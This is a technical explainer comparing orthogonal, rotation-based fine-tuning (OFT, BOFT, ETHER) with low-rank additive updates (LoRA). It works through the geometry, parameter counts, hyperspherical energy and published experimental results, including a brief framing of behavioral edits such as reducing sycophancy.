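# Orthogonal and rotation-based fine-tuning compared with additive low-rank updates for changing model behavior

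## How fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by adding or by rotating

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its knowledge and behavior depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task or change its behavior. Two families of methods reduce the computing resources this requires by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small learned matrix to each weight matrix, while orthogonal finetuning (OFT) multiplies each weight matrix by a learned rotation.

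Advocates of rotation think it may often be a better choice than LoRA, the usual method. Rotation preserves the angles between a layer's neurons, and they believe these angles hold much of what the model learned in pretraining. If so, editing by rotation should do less damage to the model's other abilities, and the edit may carry over better to new situations. The preservation of angles has a one-line proof, but whether rotation does less damage is an empirical question.

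### A layer as a matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which turn a list of d numbers, x, into a list of n numbers, z. A layer's weights form a matrix W with d rows and n columns, and the layer computes z = Wᵀx, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Each column of W is a neuron, the vector of weights that produces one output. The i-th output is the dot product of neuron wᵢ and x, which equals the length of wᵢ times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. A neuron's direction therefore determines which inputs produce a large output, and its length scales that output.

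*Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced OFT, uses this convention. Many other papers write z = Wx, which makes the neurons the rows of W. The two conventions are equivalent, but multiplying W on the left in one corresponds to multiplying it on the right in the other, which makes results about rotations easy to misread.

### Adding

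Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The new matrix is W = W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is the pretrained matrix and ΔW can be any matrix. This is flexible but takes a lot of memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 GB.

In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that the change a model needs during adaptation has low rank, meaning that it acts on only a few independent directions. They therefore restricted ΔW to a product BA, where B is d by r, A is r by n, and r is small. The product has rank at most r, however large d and n are. W₀ stays frozen and only B and A train. One of the two starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model, and a constant factor α/r scales the product. On GPT-3, whose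 matrices had a full rank as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. At rank 4, with only two kinds of attention matrix adapted, the file for each new task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

### Rotating

An orthogonal matrix R is a square matrix with RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying a set of vectors by R applies the same rotation or reflection to all of them. OFT learns one such R for each layer and sets W = RW₀. Training starts with R = I, so it too begins from the pretrained model.

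The dot products between all pairs of neurons are the entries of WᵀW. Rotating W₀ by R leaves them unchanged, because (RW₀)ᵀ(RW₀) = W₀ᵀRᵀRW₀ = W₀ᵀW₀. Lengths and angles both follow from dot products, so every neuron keeps its length and every pair keeps its angle. The layer's hyperspherical energy, which is high when neuron directions crowd together, also stays the same.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows the same fact in another way. It writes any matrix as W₀ = UΣVᵀ. In the convention used here, the columns of U are input directions and the columns of V are output directions. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer carries each input direction to its output direction. The list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum. A rotation gives RW₀ = (RU)ΣVᵀ, which turns the input directions but leaves the singular values and output directions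 unchanged, whereas an additive update can change all three.

Rotating the weights is also equivalent to leaving them unchanged and first rotating the input in the opposite direction, since (RW₀)ᵀx = W₀ᵀ(Rᵀx). Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this identity in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* to speed up training, because rotating one input vector takes far less computation than rotating a whole matrix.

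### Two neurons, worked through

A small example layer has two inputs and two neurons, with weight vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so they are 53.1° apart. We can edit the layer by rotating both vectors by 30°, or by adding (0, 0.5) to w₁ and leaving w₂ unchanged. The addition is a rank-one LoRA update, with B the column (0, 0.5) and A the row (1, 0).

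| | Original | Both rotated by 30° | (0, 0.5) added to w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | (1, 0) | (0.866, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| w₂ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.120, 0.993) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Length of w₁ | 1 | 1 | 1.118 |
| Length of w₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Angle between them | 53.1° | 53.1° | 26.6° |
| Singular values | 1.265 and 0.632 | 1.265 and 0.632 | 1.460 and 0.342 |
| Distance the weights moved | – | 0.732 | 0.5 |

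The rotation preserves the geometry, and the addition halves the angle. But the rotation moves the weights further, as measured by the square root of the summed squared changes to the weights (last row).

For the input (0, 1), the original layer returns (0, 0.8). After the addition it returns (0.5, 0.8), and after the rotation (0.5, 0.993). Both edits raise the first output by the same amount, but the rotation also changes the second. For the input (1, 0), the addition changes nothing, while the rotation takes the output from (1, 0.6) to (0.866, 0.120). If "less damage" means leaving outputs unrelated to the edit unchanged, the addition does less damage in this example. Real LoRA updates usually affect every neuron, so the difference is rarely this clear. Rotation is preferable only if preserving the relations among neurons matters more than preserving individual outputs, which a two-neuron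 example cannot establish.

The example also shows that each method can produce weight matrices the other can't. A rotation can't produce the edited layer in the last column, because rotations preserve the angles between vectors. A rank-one LoRA update can't produce the 30° rotation, because the rotation written as an addition is (R − I)W₀, which has rank two here. In a large layer, a rotation can amount to an additive change of very high rank. After training, either kind of edit can be merged into a single ordinary weight matrix that takes no extra time to run, so the lasting difference between the methods is which matrices training can reach.

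### Counting parameters

To compare the two methods fairly, researchers usually give them the same number of trained parameters. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, for example, has 16,777,216 weights.

For LoRA of rank 8, B has 4096 × 8 = 32,768 entries and A has as many again, for a total of 65,536.

For a rotation, the parameter count depends on how one builds R. Qiu and colleagues use the Cayley transform, R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, which yields a rotation whenever Q is skew-symmetric, meaning that its diagonal is zero and each entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above. Only the entries above the diagonal are free, so a Q of size b by b has b(b − 1)/2 parameters. The two-neuron example has one parameter, and setting it to tan 15° ≈ 0.268 gives the 30° rotation. The full 4096 dimensions would require 8,386,560 parameters, which is half as many as full fine-tuning and still far too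 many. OFT therefore makes R block-diagonal, splitting the 4096 input coordinates into groups and rotating only within each group. Groups of 32 give 128 blocks with 32 × 31/2 = 496 parameters each, for a total of 63,488. R is still orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles exactly, but it can no longer mix coordinates from different groups.

Both parameter counts are about 0.4% of the matrix's, and this pairing of rank 8 with blocks of 32 recurs in practice. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it on the language model DeBERTaV3-base, with 1.33 million parameters for LoRA and 1.29 million for OFT. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used it on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20.19 million for LoRA and 17.55 million for OFT. The gap is wider for Qwen2.5-7B because most of its matrices are not square, and LoRA's count, r(d + n), grows with the number of outputs,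 while OFT's, d(b − 1)/2, does not.

The letter r is the rank in LoRA, where a larger r means more parameters, but it is the number of blocks in the original OFT paper, where a larger r means fewer parameters. Hugging Face's documentation page *OFT*, for a software library that implements both methods, recommends setting the block size instead of r, with 32 as the default.

Even with the same number of trainable parameters, LoRA and OFT allow different changes to a weight matrix. LoRA can add any low-rank update, however large, while OFT's change can have full rank but must preserve the matrix's singular values.

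### Three properties that often run together

People who call rotation the gentler method tend to mean several things at once, but a method can have one of these properties without the others.

An exact rotation on the input side preserves the length, or norm, of every neuron, along with the angles and the spectrum. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds through any number of merges and restarts, and lists popular implementations for which it fails. Some add a learned scale. Others rotate on the output side, which mixes neurons with one another, preserving the spectrum but changing the lengths and angles. For example, mixing w₁ and w₂ by a 30° rotation on that side would give them lengths of 1.233 and 0.693. Still others replace the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform with a short series, so R is only nearly orthogonal.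 The resulting error is usually small. Zhao and colleagues measured it in 5,184 trained blocks at the default setting, and the worst block could stretch a vector by less than 1%.

Preserving norms barely limits how far the weights can move. Rotating the two neurons by 180° turns each into its negative, which is twice its length away from where it started. Every output flips sign, yet every length, angle and singular value stays the same. Limiting the change requires a separate constraint. Constrained OFT, a variant from the original paper, keeps the distance between R and I below a chosen limit, but ordinary OFT and LoRA have no such constraint. Ordinary OFT stays close to the original weights because of how it is trained. Qiu and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that Q starts at zero and tends to stay near it, because learning rates are small and runs are short. So if a rotated model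 forgets less than a LoRA model, the reason may be the preserved angles, or it may be that the rotated model's weights moved less.

**Learning direction and size separately.** An update can use one set of parameters for the direction of each neuron's weight vector and another for its length. The original OFT paper does this in re-scaled OFT, which adds one positive multiplier per neuron. These multipliers preserve the angles between neurons but change their lengths. The additive adapters DoRA and DeLoRA also separate direction from length, without rotating the pretrained matrix as a whole.

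Even the strictest of these properties describes only the weights. Li, Yang and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that preserving the geometry causes a model to retain its knowledge.

### What counts as a successful behavioral edit

Most fine-tuning research trains models to do a task, such as solving mathematics problems or drawing a particular cat. A behavioral edit is a change to the weights that is meant to alter a disposition, such as how honest a model is, what it refuses, or how readily it flatters. For example, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as changing a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The model already has the knowledge, so the edit has to change how the model uses it.

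An experiment on such an edit can answer up to three questions.

Whether the target behavior changed is the easiest thing to measure, and too often the only thing measured. An edit meant to reduce sycophancy passes this test if the model now keeps its correct answers under pressure.

Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities it had before, which is called forgetting. Keeping those abilities is called retention. Huang and colleagues argue that a score on the target task alone is misleading, because a method that gains in mathematics but loses as much in factual recall and instruction following has broken the model rather than adapted it. When fine-tuning targets a behavior, the lost ability can be closely related to that behavior. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a user's influence can also impair a model's ability to change its mind for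 good reasons. A model that never changes its mind would score perfectly on a crude sycophancy test but be worse to work with. The geometric argument for rotation bears most directly on whether other abilities survive fine-tuning.

Out-of-distribution generalization is an edit's effect on situations unlike those it was trained on. It is the hardest of the three to test and probably the most important for safety, since nobody can train on every situation a deployed model will encounter. The algebra above doesn't imply that a rotated edit should generalize better, so that question has to be settled by experiments. Sycophancy shows why a narrow test can mislead. Yao and colleagues measured 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages and found two sycophantic behaviors with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models and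 present in every checkpoint that had gone through later training. An edit that removed only the other behavior could appear to work on prompts like those it was trained on, while the model might still drop its answers when users object.

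## Orthogonal finetuning and the hyperspherical energy argument

The claim that rotation protects a model's existing knowledge goes back to the 2023 paper in which Qiu and colleagues introduced OFT. They wanted to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, without damaging its ability to generate images, but they had no good measure of how much of that ability a change to the weights would destroy. The usual proxy is the distance between the old and new weights, which is one reason people fine-tune with small learning rates. Qiu and colleagues argued that distance alone is not enough, and they proposed tracking how the neurons in a layer are positioned relative to one another.

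### The energy of a layer

Their measure, hyperspherical energy, is older than OFT. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, took it from the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of electrons that repel one another on the surface of a sphere. Scale every neuron to length 1, so that it becomes a point on a sphere, and treat the points as electrons. If ŵᵢ is neuron wᵢ divided by its length, the energy of the layer is

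HE(W) = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖, summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. Two neurons that point in nearly the same direction are close together on the sphere, so they add a large term.

The two neurons from the earlier example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), are 0.894 apart, so the energy is 2/0.894 = 2.24. Adding (0, 0.5) to w₁ halves the angle between them. The scaled neurons are then 0.460 apart, and the energy rises to 4.35.

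A shared rotation R does not change the energy, because it preserves lengths and angles. Scaling Rwᵢ to length 1 gives Rŵᵢ, and Rŵᵢ and Rŵⱼ are as far apart as ŵᵢ and ŵⱼ were, so every term in the sum stays the same. The example layer has energy 2.24 after a rotation by 30° or any other angle.

However, constant energy does not imply a rotation. In a layer with many neurons, different arrangements can have the same total energy. The total also doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, so if w₁ and w₂ swap places, the energy is still 2.24 even though the two outputs have swapped. OFT preserves the angle between every pair of neurons, which is a stronger property than preserving the energy.

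OFT also uses the energy differently from earlier work. The 2018 paper treated high energy as a sign of redundant neurons and added it to the training loss as a penalty, to push neurons apart. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020) trained networks from scratch by rotating randomly chosen neurons, and reports that slightly higher initial energy was associated with much worse performance on new data. Qiu and colleagues instead keep the energy at its pretrained value, because lowering it might destroy the structure that pretraining built. The earlier results therefore give OFT only indirect support. They suggest that spread-out neurons help a network learn, but they don't show whether keeping the energy constant helps a trained network retain what it learned.

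### How OFT learns a rotation

Ordinary training can't adjust the entries of R directly, because almost any small change to them would stop R from being orthogonal. OFT instead trains the skew-symmetric matrix Q and computes R from it by the Cayley transform:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹.

To see that R is orthogonal, transpose it. Since Qᵀ = −Q, the result is Rᵀ = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q), and so

RᵀR = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q)(I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹.

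The two middle factors contain only I and Q, so they commute, and the product simplifies to I. The inverse always exists. If (I − Q)v = 0 for some vector v, then v = Qv, so vᵀv = vᵀQv. Since vᵀQv = 0 for every skew-symmetric Q, v must be zero.

In two dimensions, Q has one free parameter, q, and R rotates vectors by 2 arctan(q). Setting q = 1 gives a 90° rotation, and no finite q gives exactly 180°. The transform also can't produce reflections, but Qiu and colleagues found that excluding them made no difference in practice.

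Training starts with every Q = 0. Each step builds every diagonal block of R from its own small Q, multiplies the frozen W₀ by R, runs a batch of examples through the network, and uses the gradient of the loss to update the free entries of each Q.

Constrained OFT (COFT) enforces its radius limit, ‖R − I‖ ≤ ε, by limiting the size of Q, which has nearly the same effect because the Cayley transform is approximately I + 2Q for small Q. If a training step moves Q outside the allowed radius, COFT moves it back to the edge. The paper used tight limits, with ε set to 0.00006 for teaching the model a single subject and 0.001 for the other tasks. Hugging Face's library includes the limit as an option but leaves it off by default, so most people who use OFT there probably don't use it.

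### The flower test

To show that directions matter more than lengths, Qiu and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on 1,000 photographs of flowers. The network computed each feature as the usual dot product of a neuron w and an image patch x, which equals ‖w‖‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. After training, the researchers gave the reconstruction stage only part of this product. It still rebuilt the flowers almost perfectly from cos θ alone, apart from some color distortion, but its output from ‖w‖‖x‖ alone contained no useful information.

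The magnitude half of this test was unlikely to succeed. For a given patch, ‖w‖‖x‖ differs between neurons only by a constant factor, so the reconstruction stage received many scaled copies of one map instead of many different features.

A bigger problem with using the test to support OFT is that θ is the angle between a neuron and its input, while hyperspherical energy depends on the angles between neurons. Rotating all the neurons together preserves the angles between them but changes each neuron's angle to its input, which the flower images in the test depended on. The test is decent evidence that rotating neurons is an effective way to change the images a network produces, but it gives no reason to think that rotating them all together preserves the rest of the network's knowledge.

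### What the image experiments found

In one set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a few photographs of a particular subject, such as someone's dog, and then prompted it to show that subject in new scenes. They compared OFT with LoRA, applied to the same layers, and with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model's weights directly, using 30 subjects with 25 prompts each. OFT reproduced the subjects somewhat more faithfully, scoring 0.632 on DINO similarity, which measures how closely the generated subject resembles the real one. DreamBooth scored 0.614 and LoRA 0.613, while real photographs scored 0.703. OFT and LoRA tied at 0.237 on how well the picture matched the prompt.

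The gaps were wider when the model had to follow a guide image: an edge drawing, a map labeling each region of the scene, or a set of facial landmarks.

| Task and measure | LoRA | OFT | Constrained OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges: overlap with the guide (higher is better) | 0.168 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| Region map: overlap with the guide, % (higher is better) | 22.98 | 27.06 | 26.92 |
| Facial landmarks: error (lower is better) | 7.68 | 7.07 | 6.92 |
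| Region map: FID, distance from real images (lower is better) | 30.9 | – | 30.8 |

OFT also learned faster and from less data. On faces, LoRA needed 20 passes through the data to match the accuracy OFT reached after 8. On region maps, OFT converged with 5% of the training images, while LoRA needed 50%.

Three rows of the table measure how well the model learned its new task. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, comes closest to measuring whether the images were still good, and LoRA and COFT have practically equal FID scores. None of these scores compares the model's images of unrelated subjects before and after fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about retention.

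The number of blocks made a large difference too. On region maps, OFT scored 27.06% with four blocks, 24.09% with eight and 21.0% with 16, the last of which is below LoRA's 22.98%. All three versions preserve the energy exactly, so the energy can't explain why the looser rotations, with fewer blocks, did better.

The best evidence that OFT protects a model is that it tolerates overtraining better than DreamBooth or LoRA. After 2,000 steps on a cat that was supposed to wear a yellow shirt, DreamBooth had begun to produce collapsed images and LoRA gave the cat yellow fur, while OFT still produced the cat in its shirt. Qiu and colleagues also had 50 people choose among the three methods' images for 28 combinations of subject and prompt. At 1,000 steps, where the methods typically do best, OFT got 45.1% of the votes for overall quality, DreamBooth 35.7% and LoRA 19.2%. At 10,000 steps, OFT got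 87.6%, DreamBooth 11.6% and LoRA 0.8%.

It is unclear whether constant energy explains OFT's results. Qiu and colleagues plotted the energy over 3,000 steps, and it drifts for DreamBooth and LoRA but stays flat for OFT. However, the plot's vertical axis runs only from about 199.95 to 199.965, so the energy changed by roughly a hundredth of a percent even when images visibly fell apart. Such tiny changes may do great harm, as the experiments on training from scratch might suggest, or the harm may have come from something else that changed at the same time.

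A comparison in the paper's appendix points to the size of the rotation rather than the energy. OFT's images had also collapsed by step 9,000, even though its energy was the same as on the first step. COFT, trained at the same learning rate but with the radius limit, still produced good images. The two methods preserve the angles between neurons equally well and differ only in how far they let the neurons rotate.

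### What constant energy does not guarantee

The algebra shows how a layer can lose its function while its hyperspherical energy stays fixed. Rotating a layer's weights has the same effect as applying the inverse rotation to its input, so the layer can still produce the same set of outputs. But different inputs now produce them, and a layer contributes to a network mostly through how it maps inputs to outputs.

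Rotating the example layer by 90° changes its neurons to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons keep their lengths, the angle between them is still 53.1° and the energy is still 2.24. But the layer's outputs change. For the input (1, 0), the original layer returns (1, 0.6) and the rotated one returns (0, −0.8).

The rotation would leave the layer's output unchanged if the input rotated with it, because (RW₀)ᵀ(Rx) = W₀ᵀx. But OFT learns a separate rotation for each layer, and nothing in the method makes the signals from earlier layers rotate to match.

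How much a layer's outputs can change depends on the size of the rotation. For neuron wᵢ and input x,

|(Rwᵢ)ᵀx − wᵢᵀx| ≤ ‖R − I‖ · ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖x‖,

where ‖R − I‖ is the furthest that R moves any vector of length 1. In two dimensions this is 0.518 for a rotation by 30° and 1.414 for one by 90°. Energy appears nowhere in the bound. COFT limits this quantity, and plain OFT does not. Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *ETHER*, make the same point about practice: OFT's matrix can move far from the identity during training, and the model may then diverge substantially from the pretrained one. An additive update obeys a similar bound, with the length of the change to each neuron in place of ‖R − I‖ · ‖wᵢ‖. A radius limit could therefore protect a LoRA model too.

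Unlike a general additive update, a rotation is guaranteed to preserve a layer's singular values. The largest of these, the spectral norm, is the most the layer can stretch any input. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization*, argue that keeping this norm fixed helps training stability and generalization. The fixed norm seems a more plausible reason for OFT's slow decay than the energy does, since a long training run is less likely to become unstable if a layer can't amplify its inputs more than before. The 2023 image experiments can't separate this explanation from the others. The most direct test is to train the same matrix without requiring it to be orthogonal, but the results of that test conflict. Qiu and colleagues got no realistic images, while Bini and colleagues found no significant difference.

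### Mixing more coordinates with fewer parameters

Splitting a layer's inputs into blocks keeps the parameter count down, but the grouping is arbitrary. For example, coordinates 1 to 32 rotate only among themselves because they are adjacent. Liu and colleagues' method, Orthogonal Butterfly (BOFT), removes this restriction by multiplying several block rotations together, each with a different grouping. The pattern of groupings comes from the fast Fourier transform.

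With eight coordinates, the first rotation mixes the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The next mixes 1–3, 2–4, 5–7 and 6–8, and the last mixes 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 4–8. After all three, each output coordinate can depend on every input coordinate. Each pair needs one parameter, so the total is 12, compared with 28 for an unrestricted rotation in eight dimensions. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the combined rotation preserves the neurons' lengths, the angles between them and their hyperspherical energy.

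In general, m rotations with blocks of size b on d coordinates take (b − 1)dm/2 parameters. For d = 4096, 12 rotations with blocks of size 2 are enough to connect all the coordinates, and they take 24,576 parameters. OFT with blocks of size 32 takes 63,488 and connects only coordinates in the same block. However, 24,576 parameters can't describe every rotation in 4096 dimensions. The formula counts independent degrees of freedom, which *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026) distinguishes from the number of values that the Hugging Face adapter actually trains. Comparisons "at equal parameters" need to specify which count they use.

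Liu and colleagues repeated the facial-landmark task with all three methods at several sizes. These are the errors:

| Trained parameters | LoRA | OFT | BOFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 2.7 million | 8.878 | 8.876 | 8.070 |
| 10 to 13 million | 8.062 | 6.537 | 6.387 |
| 20 to 21 million | 8.038 | 6.407 | 5.667 |

At the smallest size, OFT had no advantage over LoRA. Its lead appeared only with larger blocks, while LoRA gained almost nothing from going beyond 10 million parameters. As in the earlier result with different numbers of blocks, preserving angles was not enough by itself, and the rotation also needed enough freedom to help on these tasks.

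Liu and colleagues also tested rotation on language models, where the differences were much smaller. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original model scored 45.7%, the better of two LoRA settings 47.3%, OFT 47.5% and BOFT 47.9%. After training on mathematics, the scores on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, were 50.2% for LoRA, 50.1% for OFT and 50.6% for BOFT. OFT and BOFT used about half as many parameters as LoRA in these comparisons, which is good evidence that rotation uses parameters efficiently. The results are only weak evidence that it preserves knowledge better, because LoRA also raised the MMLU score.

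BOFT's edit is a product of several rotations, so one can remove them one at a time by replacing each with the identity. This could be useful for behavioral edits. When Liu and colleagues removed the rotations this way in an image model, without any retraining, its images changed smoothly from ones that followed the facial landmarks to ones that Stable Diffusion would have generated without the edit.

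### Reducing the time and memory

Both OFT and BOFT take a lot of computation to train. Bini and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations in one backward pass, the part of a training step that computes gradients, on Llama-2-7B. LoRA took 6.85 trillion operations and OFT took 25.26 trillion. BOFT takes slightly longer than OFT because it multiplies more matrices.

Most of the computation in the original OFT went into recomputing RW₀ at every training step, which takes about 69 billion multiplications for a full rotation of a 4096 by 4096 matrix. OFTv2, the scalable version from 2025, instead rotates each input and then passes it through W₀, which takes about 34 million multiplications per input. The overall reduction is much smaller than the ratio of these two figures, because a training step processes thousands of inputs and each needs its own rotation. Qiu and colleagues report a speedup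 over the original OFT of up to tenfold in their summary and threefold in their description of a run on Qwen2.5-7B. They also report that OFTv2 uses a third of the memory.

OFTv2 also replaces the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform with the first few terms of the series I + Q + Q² + …, which converges when the norm of Q is below 1. This condition keeps every rotation angle below 90°, although Qiu and colleagues found that slightly exceeding the limit did no harm. Hugging Face's documentation recommends the series for speed but warns that it may slightly reduce performance, and the exact inverse is the default.

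With both changes, rotation takes about as much time and memory as LoRA. The table gives training times on eight H100 GPUs and peak memory for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image model. "4-bit" means the frozen weights are stored in compressed form, which is called QLoRA when used with LoRA and QOFT when used with OFTv2.

| | LoRA | OFTv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, time | 12 min 10 s | 15 min 10 s |
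| Llama-2-13B, time | 17 min 0 s | 19 min 50 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit, time | 3 h 25 min | 3 h 19 min 30 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4-bit, time | 12 h 51 min 45 s | 12 h 27 min 45 s |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, memory | 52.33 GB | 52.32 GB |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 4-bit, memory | 41.60 GB | 41.53 GB |

At full precision OFTv2 is still 17 to 25% slower. With compressed weights it is about 3% faster.

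The same paper has results that look like strong support for the claim about preserved knowledge, though only on mathematics tests. Qiu and colleagues trained compressed Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 36.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. QLoRA lowered the score to 19.7%, while QOFT raised it slightly, to 37.6%. QLoRA also lowered this model's scores on several other mathematics tests where QOFT didn't. Unlike these tests, Huang and colleagues' PEFT-Arena benchmark also measures abilities outside the subject of the training data.

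The learning rates make the result hard to interpret. Each method used the best of the same four rates, none above 0.0001, but rotation usually needs a higher rate than LoRA. In three of the paper's four other language experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave OFTv2 a rate four times LoRA's, for example 0.0008 against 0.0002 on GSM8K. With rates limited to 0.0001, QOFT may have changed the model less than QLoRA did, and a smaller change would have protected the model's abilities whether or not it preserved the angles.

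## What happened when the orthogonality constraint was removed

If OFT works because it keeps energy constant, then training the same matrix without the orthogonality constraint should give worse results. Bini and colleagues tested this on two of the image tasks from the original OFT paper.

### The unconstrained control

The control, called Naive, multiplies each frozen weight matrix by a block-diagonal matrix N, just as OFT multiplies it by R. N starts at the identity, has the same four blocks as R and trains at the same learning rate. But the control trains the entries of N directly, without the Cayley transform, so it can stretch neurons and change the angles between them. It also has about twice as many degrees of freedom, because all b² entries of a block of size b can vary independently.

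Both methods fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw 30 particular subjects and, separately, to follow region maps.

| Task and measure | OFT | Unconstrained control |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects: DINO similarity (higher is better) | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| Subjects: CLIP image similarity (higher is better) | 0.794 | 0.793 |
| Subjects: match to the prompt (higher is better) | 0.241 | 0.245 |
| Subjects: diversity of images (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.730 |
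| Region maps: overlap with the guide, % (higher is better) | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Region maps: accuracy, % (higher is better) | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Region maps: FID (lower is better) | 31.1 | 29.9 |

OFT is slightly ahead on three measures and the control on four. The most noticeable gap, in FID, favors the control. Bini and colleagues also plotted how far each method moved the energy from its pretrained value, but did not print the numbers. On both tasks, the energy does not change under OFT but does under the control. The control therefore did about as well as OFT without preserving the energy, which OFT was designed to protect.

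Learning rates may explain why Qiu and colleagues' unconstrained version produced no realistic images. Bini and colleagues found that OFT and an unconstrained control work best in the same range of learning rates but differ at high ones, so a control trained at too high a rate could fail for reasons that have little to do with energy. At ten times the usual rate, both methods stopped following the prompt, while LoRA's images collapsed quickly. Bini and colleagues infer that OFT is stable because it multiplies the weights, rather than because it keeps the energy constant.

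This is good evidence that constant energy does not cause OFT's scores on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about retention. All seven measures concern images of the kind each model was trained to produce, and nobody checked what either model had forgotten about everything else. The subject runs were also short, at 1,400 steps, and Bini and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each. The control might still have deteriorated badly in runs of 10,000 steps, where OFT had its largest lead in the original paper. The experiment used only an image model, so it doesn't show what happens to a language model's knowledge.

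### Reflections with a fixed distance

Bini and colleagues' own method, ETHER, replaces OFT's rotation with a reflection. It learns a vector u of length 1 and multiplies the weights by

H = I − 2uuᵀ.

For a single neuron w, this gives Hw = w − 2u(uᵀw), where uᵀw is how far w extends along u. Subtracting the component along u once would remove it, so subtracting it twice reverses it. Everything perpendicular to u stays the same, as in a mirror. H is called a Householder reflection, and because it is orthogonal, it preserves the same geometry as OFT's rotations.

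The distance from H to the identity, measured as the square root of the summed squared entries of H − I, is 2 for every u. This is because H − I equals −2uuᵀ, and the squared entries of uuᵀ sum to 1 when u has length 1. Training can therefore change the direction of the reflection but not its distance from the identity. If the layer has n blocks with a reflection in each, the distance is fixed at 2√n.

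A distance of 2 is small for a large matrix. In 4096 dimensions, pairing up the coordinates and rotating every pair by 1.8° moves the matrix as far as the reflection does, although the reflection concentrates the whole change in one direction.

But the fixed distance also means that no choice of u makes H equal to I, so ETHER can't start from the pretrained model or make a very slight edit. This seems to hurt when the model has to learn the fine details of a subject. On that task, ETHER scored 0.567 on DINO similarity and OFT scored 0.652. On region maps, ETHER matched OFT at 24.6% while using 0.1 million parameters to OFT's 13.2 million.

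ETHER+ relaxes the reflection by using two unit vectors:

H⁺ = I − uuᵀ + vvᵀ.

When u and v are equal, the two terms cancel and H⁺ is the identity. Bini and colleagues show that the distance between H⁺ and the identity never exceeds 2. The exact distance is √2 sin φ, where φ is the angle between u and v, so it never exceeds √2, or about 1.41.

H⁺ is usually not orthogonal. It stretches one direction by a factor of 1 + sin φ and shrinks another by a factor of 1 − sin φ. When u and v are perpendicular, it doubles the first direction and erases the second. ETHER+ also applies a second matrix of this kind on the output side of W, which mixes the neurons. ETHER+ therefore preserves almost none of the geometry that OFT does, and in Bini and colleagues' plots it changes the energy even more than the unconstrained control.

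It still had the best subject-similarity score, 0.666, with 0.4 million parameters compared with OFT's 11.6 million. On region maps it reached 27.3% overlap, compared with 24.5% for OFT, and its FID was about the same as OFT's. The difference in overlap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the original OFT paper reported 27.06% for OFT on that task.

Bini and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, then tested it on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, without worked examples in the prompt.

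| | Trained parameters | MMLU, % | ARC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 41.81 | 42.92 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 4.19 million | 43.61 | 46.16 |
| OFT | 2.09 million | 42.92 | 44.88 |
| ETHER | 0.26 million | 44.57 | 45.14 |
| ETHER+ | 1.04 million | 44.87 | 46.50 |

ETHER+ scored highest on both tests, so a method without the orthogonality constraint can also do well on a language model. But every method raised both scores, so there was no forgetting to compare. The language experiments also did not include the unconstrained control.

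### Whether distance matters more than energy

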